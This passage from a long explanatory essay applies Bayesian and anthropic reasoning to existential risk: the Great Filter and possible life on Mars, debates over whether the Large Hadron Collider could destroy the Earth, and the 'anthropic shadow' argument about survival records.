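| A later step behind us is hard | 45% | 20% | 9% | about 81% |

The discovery is just as strong evidence against a hard origin of life as before. However, it doesn't change the relative odds of the other two hypotheses, because it has a 20% chance under each. Those odds remain 10 to 45, so no evidence of simple life, however conclusive, could raise the probability of a filter ahead above 10/55, or about 18%. The likelihood ratio a/b falls from 200 to 2, because b is an average over the alternatives and including the third hypothesis raises it from 0.1% to about 10%.

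Bostrom accepts that if we found very simple life, we could still hope that the filter was behind us. He thinks fossils of more complex life would be worse news, because they would rule out more of the past steps as the filter. For example, we could split the 45% for a later past step into 30% for a step before the first animals, such as the complex cell, and 15% for a step after them, such as tool-using intelligence. If the chance of finding an animal fossil on Mars is 1% when every step up to animals is easy, and one in 100,000 when any of them is hard, finding one would raise the probability of a filter ahead from 10% to about 40%. The only serious alternative would be that intelligence is the hard step, and the ruins of a Martian city would rule that out too. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) applies the same principle to any life beyond Earth, which is worse news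 the closer it is to our stage of development.

Finding no life on Mars would be only mildly good news. With the figures in the table, the chance of finding none is 80% if the filter is ahead and about 90% otherwise, so a lifeless Mars would lower the probability of a filter ahead only from 10% to 9%. Bostrom says that a barren planet would give us "some grounds for hope". He also points out that there could be one filter behind us and another ahead, so even proof that life is extremely rare would not mean we are safe.

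### If the steps are not independent alternatives

The filter may also consist of many moderately hard steps. Hanson suggests eleven, which would be enough to explain the silence if the average chance of passing each were about one in 100, since 100¹¹ is 10²². One of these steps is avoiding self-destruction. If life on Mars showed that a single step was easy, the other ten would have to be harder, with an average chance of about one in 160. Someone who spread the difficulty evenly would then lower humanity's chance of avoiding self-destruction from an already low 1% to about 0.6%, a much smaller change than in the first calculation.

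Verendel and Häggström tested how much the argument depends on the prior. They split p into r, the probability that a planet develops simple life, and s, the probability that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours. Their first prior treats all values of r, s and q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Their second gives equal probability to each order of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which gives more weight to very small values. Both priors treat the three quantities as independent. Under both, finding simple life on another planet lowers the expected value of q, as Hanson and Bostrom would predict.

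The third prior makes r, s and q equal. This is an extreme version of the idea that some universes are generally good at producing complexity and others are bad at it. On this prior, finding life elsewhere raises the expected value of q because it suggests that every step is easier than we thought. Verendel and Häggström consider the prior too extreme, but it shows that the argument depends on some assumption about how the steps are related.

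Even in this case the good news is limited, because the product of the three equal probabilities must still be tiny to explain the silence. With N at 10²², each is unlikely to be much above one in 20 million. The discovery raises the expected value of q from about one in five billion to about one in 43 million.

### Life from a shared origin

The argument works only if life on Mars started independently of life on Earth. Meteorites knocked off one planet can land on the other, and they might have carried microbes. If life began on one planet and spread to the other, Hanson says, we would know little more than we did before, because life would still have started only once.

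Suppose that, in the first example, with two hypotheses and a posterior of 96%, there is also a 10% chance that Mars has detectable life brought from Earth by meteorites, wherever the filter is. The chance of finding life is then about 28% if the filter is ahead and about 10% if the origin of life is hard. The likelihood ratio falls from 200 to less than 3, and the posterior falls to about 24%. Biologists could restore the original ratio by showing that the Martian organisms were too different from life on Earth to be related to it.

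Hanson adds that Earth and Mars may have shared some unusual environment in which life starts easily, in which case two independent origins would not imply that life is common elsewhere. He also notes that life may have begun before the solar system formed and drifted here from another star. That would allow perhaps ten billion more years for hard steps to occur, making it easier to believe that a large part of the filter is behind us.

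### Whether the silence needs a special explanation

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that an empty galaxy should not surprise us. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply a single best guess for each step, as if those guesses were certain.

They illustrate the mistake with an invented example in which the probability of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a probability of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be less than 10⁻⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in about 21% of cases, because a few low factors are enough to make the product extremely small.

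Real uncertainty about the origin of life is far greater. Sandberg and colleagues represent it with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, and combine this with ranges for the other factors. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32, and the probability that we are alone in the galaxy is 52% before we account for having seen no one else. Accounting for that raises the probability to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on how much we assume the failure to see anyone rules out.

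The silence mostly changes the estimate for the most uncertain factor. In this model, it lowers the median fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but it lowers the median lifetime of a civilisation by at most a factor of about two. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

Uncertainty about past steps makes an empty galaxy unsurprising, which is a strong reason not to infer a filter ahead from the silence alone. This would be less reassuring if we found independent life on Mars, because that would remove much of the uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Simple life on Mars might not shrink it that far. They also describe deep uncertainty about later transitions, such as the one from RNA-based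 life to life with our kind of genetic system.

### Grace's argument from self-indication

Katja Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that we should expect a filter ahead even without evidence from Mars. Her argument depends on SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers. If the early steps are easy, many civilisations reach our stage, so SIA favours that hypothesis. Since the sky is empty, those civilisations must then fail.

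Grace illustrates this with three equally probable worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life. In every world only one planet reaches the last stage. If the filter comes before the first stage, one planet passes through all three stages and the others stay dead, which makes three inhabited stages. If the filter comes after the first stage there are five, and if it comes after the middle stage there are seven. SIA therefore weights the worlds 3:5:7. We then update on being at the middle stage, which one planet reaches in each of the first two worlds and three planets reach in the third. The odds become 1:1:3, so the probability of a filter ahead rises from the initial 1/3 to 3/5. With a realistic number of planets it would be close to 1.

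Someone who reasons this way would learn little from Mars. Suppose there are a million times as many civilisations at our stage if the filter is ahead as there are on either alternative in the table above. SIA then raises the probability that the filter is ahead from 10% to more than 99.99% before we have any evidence from Mars, so no result from there could change it much.

*SIA won't doom you*, a reply by someone who had at first accepted the argument, objects that Grace's version ignores what we know about time, such as the age of the galaxy. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, include the date of our appearance in a more detailed model and still get a similar result. In their model, civilisations arise at random, and some expand at a steady speed until they fill large regions of the universe. Civilisations like ours cannot evolve in a region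 already full. SIA favours universes with many civilisations like ours, and more of these can arise if few civilisations expand.

The resulting rule is to divide the prior probability of each value of q by q, then rescale the results to total 1. If q is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, for instance, the weights become 1 and 50, and the probability of the lower value rises to 98%. Part of the decline in the estimate of q could come from civilisations choosing not to expand. But if q is the probability of surviving multiplied by the probability of expanding after that, the rule lowers the estimates of both and so raises the estimated risk of extinction.

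Humanity's own success would reverse this shift, but a search of the sky that found no expanding civilisations would not. Once our cosmic expansion began, we would multiply each weight by q, the probability of our achieving it, which would exactly cancel the earlier division. The two values in the example would return to 50% each. Olson and Ord observe that the estimate would by then be too late to guide humanity, and we could use it only to learn about other civilisations.

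Their model makes one prediction that people could test sooner. SIA also favours slow expansion, because slow civilisations leave more room for others. Someone who thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely would have to become 99.9% confident in the slower speed. If very fast spacecraft began to look practical, that would discredit both the prediction and the pessimism about q.

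A different reply, *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, starts from the possibility that advanced civilisations run simulations of people like us. If they ran enough of these simulations, most observers with our evidence would be in universes where civilisations expand, and SIA would favour those universes instead.

### What the rovers have found

In 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover examined a rock named Cheyava Falls in Jezero crater, which once held a lake. The rock is a mudstone with small dark nodules and pale spots with dark rims. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these features are a potential biosignature, meaning they may be traces of life but could have another cause.

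The spots probably contain vivianite, an iron phosphate, and greigite, an iron sulfide, near organic carbon. Scientific American's *This Rock May Hold Proof of Life on Mars* explains that microbes often produce these minerals on Earth, but chemical reactions at high temperatures can produce them too. The likelihood ratio for life therefore depends on how often such spots form without it. The Conversation (2025) reports that the rock has no signs of the heat or acidity that the minerals usually require without microbes, although reactions involving organic compounds could also explain them. Tice says in *'The metal detector has gone off'* that sulfides form extremely slowly without life at the temperatures these rocks probably experienced. But the rocks are more than 3.5 billion years old, so even slow reactions have had a long time to occur, and there may be relevant chemistry that nobody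 has thought of.

Later work has added to the evidence without settling the matter. Another rover, Curiosity, had found chains of 10 to 12 carbon atoms, possibly fragments of fatty acids, in a mudstone in Gale crater. In February 2026 researchers estimated how much of this material had been destroyed by radiation over about 80 million years. They concluded that the non-biological sources they considered could not fully explain the original amount, according to IT-Online's *Non-biologic processes don’t fully explain Mars organics* (2026). They also said they needed to know more about how quickly such molecules break down in Martian conditions. In June, Inyama (2026) reported in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that organic molecules found by Perseverance could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and that scientists could tell which only by studying samples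 brought to Earth.

Ambiguous evidence of this kind should have little effect on the probability of a filter ahead. Suppose the table's 20% and 0.1% are the chances, under its three hypotheses, that Mars once had independent life. Suppose also that the rock's features are five times as likely if it did, which is another invented figure. The probability of independent Martian life then rises from 11% to 38%, but the probability of a filter ahead rises only from 10% to about 12%.

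Perseverance drilled a core from the rock, named Sapphire Canyon, for study on Earth. If laboratories found that ordinary chemistry had made the spots, the probability of a filter ahead would fall from 12% back to about 10%. It would also be about 10% if they found life related to ours, because the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Life that arose independently would have a ratio of 2 and raise the probability to 18%. Laboratories may not be able to tell related life from independent life from the minerals alone, since unrelated microbes could leave similar stains. Proof that something once lived in the rock might therefore not be enough for Bostrom's argument.

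In 2008 Bostrom wrote that a mission to bring back Martian samples might launch in the decade after 2010. The core is still on Mars. According to the Turkish news report *NASA, Mars'ta yaşama dair en güçlü kanıtlardan birini buldu* (TRT Haber), budget cuts have made its return uncertain, and the rovers' measurements may remain the best evidence for a long time.

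## A particle collider that might destroy the Earth

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, physicists from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collide protons and atomic nuclei at very high energies. Before they first switched it on in September 2008, some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. A collision might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle that would turn the matter around it into more strangelets. It might also change empty space into a state in which ordinary matter could not survive. Walter Wagner, a high-school physics teacher, filed a federal lawsuit in Honolulu to stop the LHC from starting (Dacey 2010, *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*).

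Physicists were confident there was no danger, mainly because all these scenarios depend on very speculative physics, as the Oxford blog Practical Ethics explained at the time. One physicist told a writer for Boing Boing (2008) that the chance of disaster was 10⁻¹⁹ and that a person had a 10⁻¹¹ chance of suddenly evaporating while shaving.

### What a catastrophe would reveal about the safety argument

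Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we should not take such figures at face value. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, the result is its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where the vertical bar means "given" and ¬A means that the argument is unsound. In their example, experts put the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument has a flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in a thousand. The first product is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure.

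Before the catastrophe, the odds were 999 to 1 that the argument was sound. The catastrophe is a million times more likely if the argument is flawed (one in a thousand) than if it is sound (one in a billion), so if it happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed. There might be nobody left to make this calculation, but it is useful beforehand because it shows that almost all of the estimated risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the experts' figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would therefore barely reduce the estimated risk.

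The least certain number in the example is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Most mistakes in a proof that black holes are harmless would not make black holes dangerous, so one in a thousand may be far too high for a collider. A flaw is still the more likely explanation of a catastrophe as long as this chance is above about one in a million. If it were one in a billion, the overall risk would equal the experts' figure, and a catastrophe would not be evidence of a flaw.

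As further evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals that found about six retractions per 100,000 papers and estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher, although physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers.

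Ord and colleagues also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the underlying theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculations may contain errors. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, the probability that the argument is sound is P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C). As evidence of how often calculations go wrong, they cite hospitals, where staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time even though lives depend on it. They consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk analysts. At that rate, an analysis with 100 independent calculations would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistake, though most would be harmless.

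Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it, but they argue that when the calculated risk is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher. They also answer the worry that no argument could ever be reassuring enough. Adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. If each has a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, both are flawed one time in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument would also undermine the second, the risk falls only to about one in ten million.

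### The evidence from cosmic rays

Physicists had a second argument, based on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Cosmic rays have been colliding with the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and some have more energy than anything the LHC can produce. According to Boing Boing, CERN's safety group concluded in 2008 that if such collisions could destroy a planet, they would already have destroyed the Earth or other astronomical bodies.

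The Earth's survival may seem to be weak evidence because of an observation selection effect. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom estimated how often cosmic catastrophes occur with a method designed to avoid this effect. The survival of other celestial bodies is less open to this objection, since people could exist on Earth even if distant stars regularly collapsed.

Physicists had already used the cosmic-ray argument to defend an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. Adrian Kent criticised their reasoning from 2000 onwards. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines two assessments of the risk from strangelets. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years to calculate an upper limit on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The limit was between one in 100,000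 and two in 100 billion, depending on their assumptions. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars and obtained a main limit of two in 100 million.

Kent's main objection is that these limits are too high for a catastrophe that would kill everyone. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of two in 100 million corresponds to an average of 120 deaths, and a risk of one in 100,000 corresponds to an average of 60,000. He calculates that, to match established policy on radiation hazards, the annual risk could be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵, even without counting future generations.

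He also found elementary mistakes in how the physicists interpreted their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and a risk of two in 100 million for each period adds up to 1, so the limit allows a high probability that the machine would destroy the Earth in that time. Busza and colleagues described an early limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed such remarks and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets sufficient on their own.

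The cosmic-ray limits depend on assumptions too. Debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon moves fast and might pass straight through or break apart, while debris from two beams meeting head-on can be almost at rest. For black holes, physicists have answered this objection by pointing to white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop the debris yet have survived. Each answer resolves an objection but adds theory and calculation that may contain further mistakes.

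Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that colleagues resisted even the basic point that a risk's impact matters as well as its probability. In his example, a probability limit of two in 100,000 still allows an average of roughly 100,000 deaths among people now alive, or very roughly 10¹³ counting future people. He thinks arguments like those of the early assessments would meet much stronger opposition today.

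Kent also warns against acting on every such calculation, because an enormous imagined loss can make almost any tiny probability seem important, a problem known as *Pascal's mugging*. Before acting on a product of probability and impact, he says, we need at least a lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses with similar products. The collider assessments gave only an upper limit on the probability. His figure of 100,000 deaths is therefore an upper limit on the average number of deaths, which could be zero.

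### Thirteen failures

Shortly after CERN switched on the LHC, a mechanical failure damaged it. Some commenters suggested that we could only have observed the machine breaking, because if it had worked, nobody would be here. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked how many failures it would take before his readers considered this explanation. He compared this to asking how many heads in a row would convince someone that a coin was fixed. The answer shows how improbable the person initially thought a fixed coin was.

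Z. M. Davis answered in the comments with a calculation. It assumes that the odds against the LHC being deadly are a billion to one, and that a safe LHC has a one in five chance of failing at each attempt. If the LHC is deadly, anyone alive to observe the result is almost certain to see a failure, because a success would have killed them. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the LHC is deadly by five. Twelve failures multiply them by about 244 million and thirteen by about 1.22 billion, so thirteen are enough to make the deadly hypothesis slightly more likely than not.

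The multiplication is correct, but it uses the wrong value for a, the probability of the outcome if the catastrophe hypothesis is true. A deadly collider is no more likely to break down than a safe one. Two other commenters, simon2 and Benya Fallenstein, pointed this out. The table shows why the mistake matters, using a million imagined cases and an invented prior of one in a thousand that the collider is deadly.

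| | The collider fails | The collider works |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadly** (1,000 cases) | 200 | 800, with no survivors |
| **Safe** (999,000 cases) | 199,800 | 799,200 |

People who see the collider fail are in one of the 200,000 cases in the middle column. The collider is deadly in 200 of these, or one in a thousand, which is the same as the prior. Taking into account that they are alive doesn't change this probability, because everyone survives a failure. Whether or not the collider is deadly, the probability of "it failed and we are alive" is one in five for one failure and about one in 1.22 billion for thirteen.

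Davis got a factor of five by leaving out the first of two steps in the calculation. The first step is to account for people's survival, which rules out 800 of the deadly cases and lowers the probability that the collider was deadly to about one in 5,000. The second is to account for the collider's failure, which multiplies the odds by five and brings the probability back to one in a thousand. Yudkowsky left out the same step in the discussion, where he set the probability that the collider was deadly given survival equal to the probability before accounting for survival.

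Yudkowsky himself had noticed that the LHC broke down weeks before its first planned collisions, so people would have been alive at that point whether or not it was deadly. He thought the argument might therefore make sense only after the planned date had passed, and asked whether someone could foresee a change in their probability but be unable to make it now. Bayes's theorem does not allow this, because a person's expected posterior must equal their prior. By the planned date, everyone already knew that the machine was broken and that they would survive the day, so surviving it gave them no new evidence.

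Failures would be evidence of danger if a deadly collider were more likely to break than a safe one. As simon2 noted, an unknown physical law could in principle both damage the machine and make its collisions deadly. a and b would then differ in the ordinary way, regardless of who survives.

### The same experiment on many planets

Davis's factor of five can return if many planets run the experiment. Suppose K planets each have a collider and the same number of people. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, so the colliders are either all deadly or all safe. Each collider is switched on once and has an independent one-in-five chance of failing.

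Now apply the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class that contains only people alive after the run. If the colliders are safe, all K planets still have people, and on average a fifth of them have seen a failure. If the colliders are deadly, everyone left has seen a failure, provided that at least one planet survives, which has a probability of 1 − (4/5)^K. The likelihood ratio for a failure is therefore

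5 × [1 − (4/5)^K]

With one planet, the ratio is 5 × 1/5, or 1, so the failure is not evidence of anything. The ratio rises to 1.8 with two planets, about 4.5 with ten, and almost exactly 5 with a hundred.

For n failures in a row, the ratio becomes 5^n × [1 − (1 − 5^−n)^K], which never exceeds K. Someone who begins with odds of a billion to one against the deadly hypothesis therefore needs more than a billion planets for any number of failures to make it more likely than not. For thirteen failures to be enough, there must be about 2.1 billion planets. Several commenters had in mind the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. The number of branches might be large enough.

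The self-indication assumption (SIA) removes the effect. It gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers, and on average a deadly collider leaves a fifth as many planets with people as a safe one. This divides the odds of the deadly hypothesis by five. Seeing a failure then multiplies them by five, restoring their original value. Fallenstein's intuitive version of this argument is that the number of branches with a broken LHC and living people is the same whether or not a working LHC would have destroyed the Earth.

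SSA gives the factor of five only under rather special conditions. One, which Nick Tarleton pointed out in the discussion, is that the physical laws must be the same everywhere. If colliders are deadly on some planets and safe on others, the cases in the table can be actual planets, and one in a thousand people who see a failure is on a deadly planet.

The reference class must also leave out everyone who lived before the run. Suppose it includes them, and that as many people live before the run as would live after it on a surviving planet. With many planets, SSA then favours the deadly hypothesis by a factor of about 1.7 before anyone switches on a collider. This is because the people before the run make up a larger share of everyone who ever lives if most planets are destroyed. A breakdown leaves the factor at 1.7, so it adds no support for the deadly hypothesis.

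Fallenstein tested the reasoning with a thought experiment about a prison. There are 10,000 prisoners, and every morning the guards take away nine-tenths of those who remain. Some prisoners believe that the people taken away are freed, and others believe that they are executed. After four mornings you are the only one left. SSA applied only to people who are still alive would multiply the odds of the execution theory by 10,000, since you are one of 10,000 living people if the others were freed and the only one if they were executed. Fallenstein thought that you had learned nothing about their fate, because your chance of being the last prisoner was one in 10,000 either way. Allan Crossman replied that he wasn't sure this held for someone who already believed in many worlds.

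The prison example is a good reason to reject the restricted reference class. On the first morning, every prisoner would have agreed that being left until last would not favour either theory. The last prisoner has learned only that this happened, and so has no reason to change that judgement. Robin Hanson at first said that deciding when to believe in a selection effect was a straightforward use of Bayes's rule. He came to agree with simon2 and Fallenstein, and said that this supported his existing acceptance of SIA. Yudkowsky said that he was using SSA without SIA and knew this was wrong, but had nothing better.

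### Other explanations for repeated failures

Even if one accepts the factor of five, b has to include every other reason a collider might keep failing. A commenter, Alejandro, thought it more likely that a secret group was sabotaging the LHC to save the world than that the world was in danger. With an invented prior of one in a million for successful saboteurs, thirteen failures would make sabotage about 99.8% likely and a deadly collider about 0.1% likely, even on Davis's assumptions. More failures would not favor a deadly collider over sabotage, because saboteurs would also make the collider fail every time. James Miller made the same point about a design flaw that would prevent the machine from ever working.

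Anders Sandberg calculated that he would start to believe in the danger after about 30 clear and unrelated mishaps, allowing for some chance of foul play.

If investigators had ruled out sabotage and bad design, a very long run of failures would be evidence of an unknown mechanism that stops the collider from working. The probability of 100 failures by luck alone is about 10⁻⁷⁰, whether the collider is safe or deadly. After such a run, a protective mechanism with a prior probability of only one in 10⁶⁰ would be a far more likely explanation than luck. If the mechanism acts only to prevent catastrophes, the failures would also be evidence that the collider is deadly. But they would suggest that it will go on failing, so the danger from the next attempt would be small. If the collider were deadly and people had merely been lucky, the next attempt would have a four in five chance of killing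 everyone.

To test for a mechanism of this kind, the physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proposed that CERN draw a card at random from a very large pack, for example one with 100 million hearts and a single spade, and not run the LHC at full energy if it drew the spade. The test's advantage is that b is known, unless someone rigs the draw. Suppose the prior for a mechanism that would force the spade to appear is one in a billion. Drawing the spade once would raise the mechanism's probability to only about 9%, but drawing it twice in a row would make the mechanism almost certain.

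Yudkowsky also asked whether, after 100 failures, it would make sense to keep the LHC ready and fire it only after a disaster such as nuclear terrorism, in the hope that the survivors would find themselves in a world without one. A commenter, Yvain, imagined ten branches with an attack in only one of them. Firing the collider would kill everyone in that branch without helping anyone in the other nine. Another commenter, prase, added that after 100 failures he would expect the next attempt to fail as well, so the plan would not work.

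### After the collider began working

CERN repaired the LHC, which produced its first collisions in November 2009 and has run for much of the time since. This rules out the hypothesis in Davis's calculation, that the machine would quickly destroy the Earth once it worked. Nobody could have observed the opposite result, but people's survival is still evidence, because it was certain if the collider was safe and impossible if it worked and was deadly.

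The years of operation are much weaker evidence about small risks. The probability of surviving was 99.9999% if the total risk so far was one in a million, as in the example from Ord and colleagues, and 99.9999999% if it was one in a billion. Survival hardly favours one figure over the other, so it cannot show whether the experts' estimate would have been right or a thousand times too low. Someone with no other information who initially thought every annual risk from 0 to 1 equally likely would still put the annual risk at one in 14 after twelve safe years. Confidence that the risk is far lower has to come from theory and the much longer record of cosmic-ray collisions.

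Not enough time has passed to exclude a slow catastrophe either. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post mentioned assumptions under which a black hole would take 27 years to consume the Earth, although another doubted that such a small object could grow at all. Dar and colleagues considered a strangelet that might take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth. According to Kent, their limit on the risk of this was 100 times weaker than their limit for a fast catastrophe. The Moon and the stars are better evidence here, because cosmic rays have been hitting them for so long that a process lasting decades, or even millions of years, would have finished.

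## Humanity's long survival

Humans have lived for at least 200,000 years, and about 80 years have passed since 1945 without a nuclear war. Both facts seem to support the hypothesis that such catastrophes happen at a low rate. How strongly they support it depends on the length of the record and on which rates one compares. Some researchers doubt that survival is good evidence, because nobody could have observed humanity's extinction.

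### Eighty years without nuclear war

If the annual risk of nuclear war is a constant r, the probability of n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. The table applies this to 80 years, with invented values of r.

| Annual risk | Probability of 80 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record favours an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 10% by more than 4,000 to 1, but over one of 1% by only about 2 to 1, and it hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%. Survival is strong evidence only against rates so high that a catastrophe would probably have happened already. Someone who initially thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely would now give the lower figure a probability of 67%, and their estimate of next year's risk would fall from 0.55% to 0.39%.

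The effect also depends on how firmly a person held their original estimate. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) starts with a 25% chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have led to nuclear war and a 4% chance each year of an equally severe crisis, which together give an annual risk of 1%. After 62 years without nuclear war, this estimate falls to about 0.64% if it was the average of a broad range of possible values, but only to 0.99% if the person was almost sure that the risk was close to 1%.

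Dynomight illustrates the difference with a game of Russian roulette. A player who knows that every revolver has bullets in half its chambers learns nothing about the gun by surviving a shot, but a player who thinks the gun is either empty or fully loaded learns that it is empty. The threat to the player's life makes no difference, because firing the gun into the ground would give the same information.

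### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record makes some catastrophes look rarer than they are. If a catastrophe had prevented humans from existing, nobody would be here to find its traces. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the possible pasts that we cannot observe for this reason.

Their simplest model concerns a volcanic eruption as large as that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. P is the chance of such an eruption in a million years, and Q is the chance that humans survive if it happens. In their example P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have an eruption, and people would survive on five of those. People would also be alive on the 50 planets without an eruption. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 1/11, would therefore have an eruption in their past. The general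 formula for this fraction is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of 1/2 is 5.5 times as large as 1/11, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who relied on their own planet's history would underestimate the risk by this factor. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They say we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed everyone. Ćirković had presented an earlier version of the model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

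They expect the problem to be worst for hazards that scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. For example, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit the Earth within the last million years, nobody would be alive to find the crater. Astronomers can estimate some other hazards more reliably by looking beyond the Earth, for instance by counting exploding stars in other galaxies.

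### Thomas's reply

The figure of 1/11 correctly gives how often survivors should expect to find eruptions in their past if the chance of an eruption is 1/2. But Thomas points out that someone studying the past knows how many eruptions there were and has to estimate the chance from that. They also have to consider that survival was much more likely if eruptions were rare.

The table shows both effects. Suppose a planet's record covers 11 periods of a million years each and contains one eruption, which people survived. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, and Q is 1/10 in both cases. The length of the record and the choice of two hypotheses are invented.

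| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| One eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both facts together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |
| One eruption, ignoring whether it was fatal | 0.54% | 39% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

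Survival strongly favours the lower chance of an eruption. Given survival, finding one eruption favours the higher chance, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two facts have the same likelihood ratio as a simple count of eruptions, because people had a one in ten chance of surviving a single eruption under either hypothesis. The anthropic shadow therefore has no effect on the final estimate.

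Thomas attributes the factor of 5.5 to base-rate neglect. Someone who knows that no eruptions were fatal should already think eruptions are rare before counting them. The count then raises the estimate, but from a very low starting point. A longer record strengthens both effects, and the estimate ends up close to the observed frequency.

The more general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* also has this property. Suppose there were N occasions on which a disaster could have happened, each with a chance α, and k disasters occurred. If each disaster had a chance β of killing everyone, the probability of this record with survivors is

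(number of ways to choose k occasions from N) × αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

Only the last factor contains β, and it does not contain α. The record is therefore most probable when α equals k/N, the observed frequency, no matter how deadly the disasters were.

The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal. Survivors are certain to find no eruptions in their past, but their survival is still evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas compares this to seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. After such a run, the chance of heads is probably close to zero, although it may be slightly higher.

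He also explains why a familiar example of survivorship bias can mislead. Suppose a researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. The fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher looked only for people who had lived that long. But if the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for it. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the people were chosen because they had survived, and not only on whether they could have died.

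### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas tests whether it matters that our existence depended on past luck. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill learns from the Earth's history how many eruptions there were and that none was fatal. She would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so no observation selection effect prevents her from discovering a fatal one. She can treat the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence that eruptions are rare.

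Jack and Jill can have almost the same evidence. Each can know the Earth's full history, the chance of surviving an eruption, that both Jack and Jill exist, and "I am Jack or Jill". The only difference is that Jack then learns "I am Jack" and Jill learns "I am Jill". Thomas argues that, given everything else they know, these two possibilities are equally likely whatever the chance of an eruption, so learning which is true should not change their estimate of that chance.

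Jack and Jill both rely on the discovery that people on Earth have survived to the present. One might object that Jack knew in advance that he would find no fatal eruption, while Jill had to check. But Jack did not know in advance that he would live on Earth.

The argument assumes that Jill should set her credences equal to the known chances, even though eruptions affect how many people exist. Thomas defends this assumption with his account of chance, covered in a later section. Someone who gives special weight to the number of observers might disagree with him about both Jill and Jack, but they would be disputing how to count observers, not whether Jack could have seen his own extinction.

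### How often a species like ours dies out

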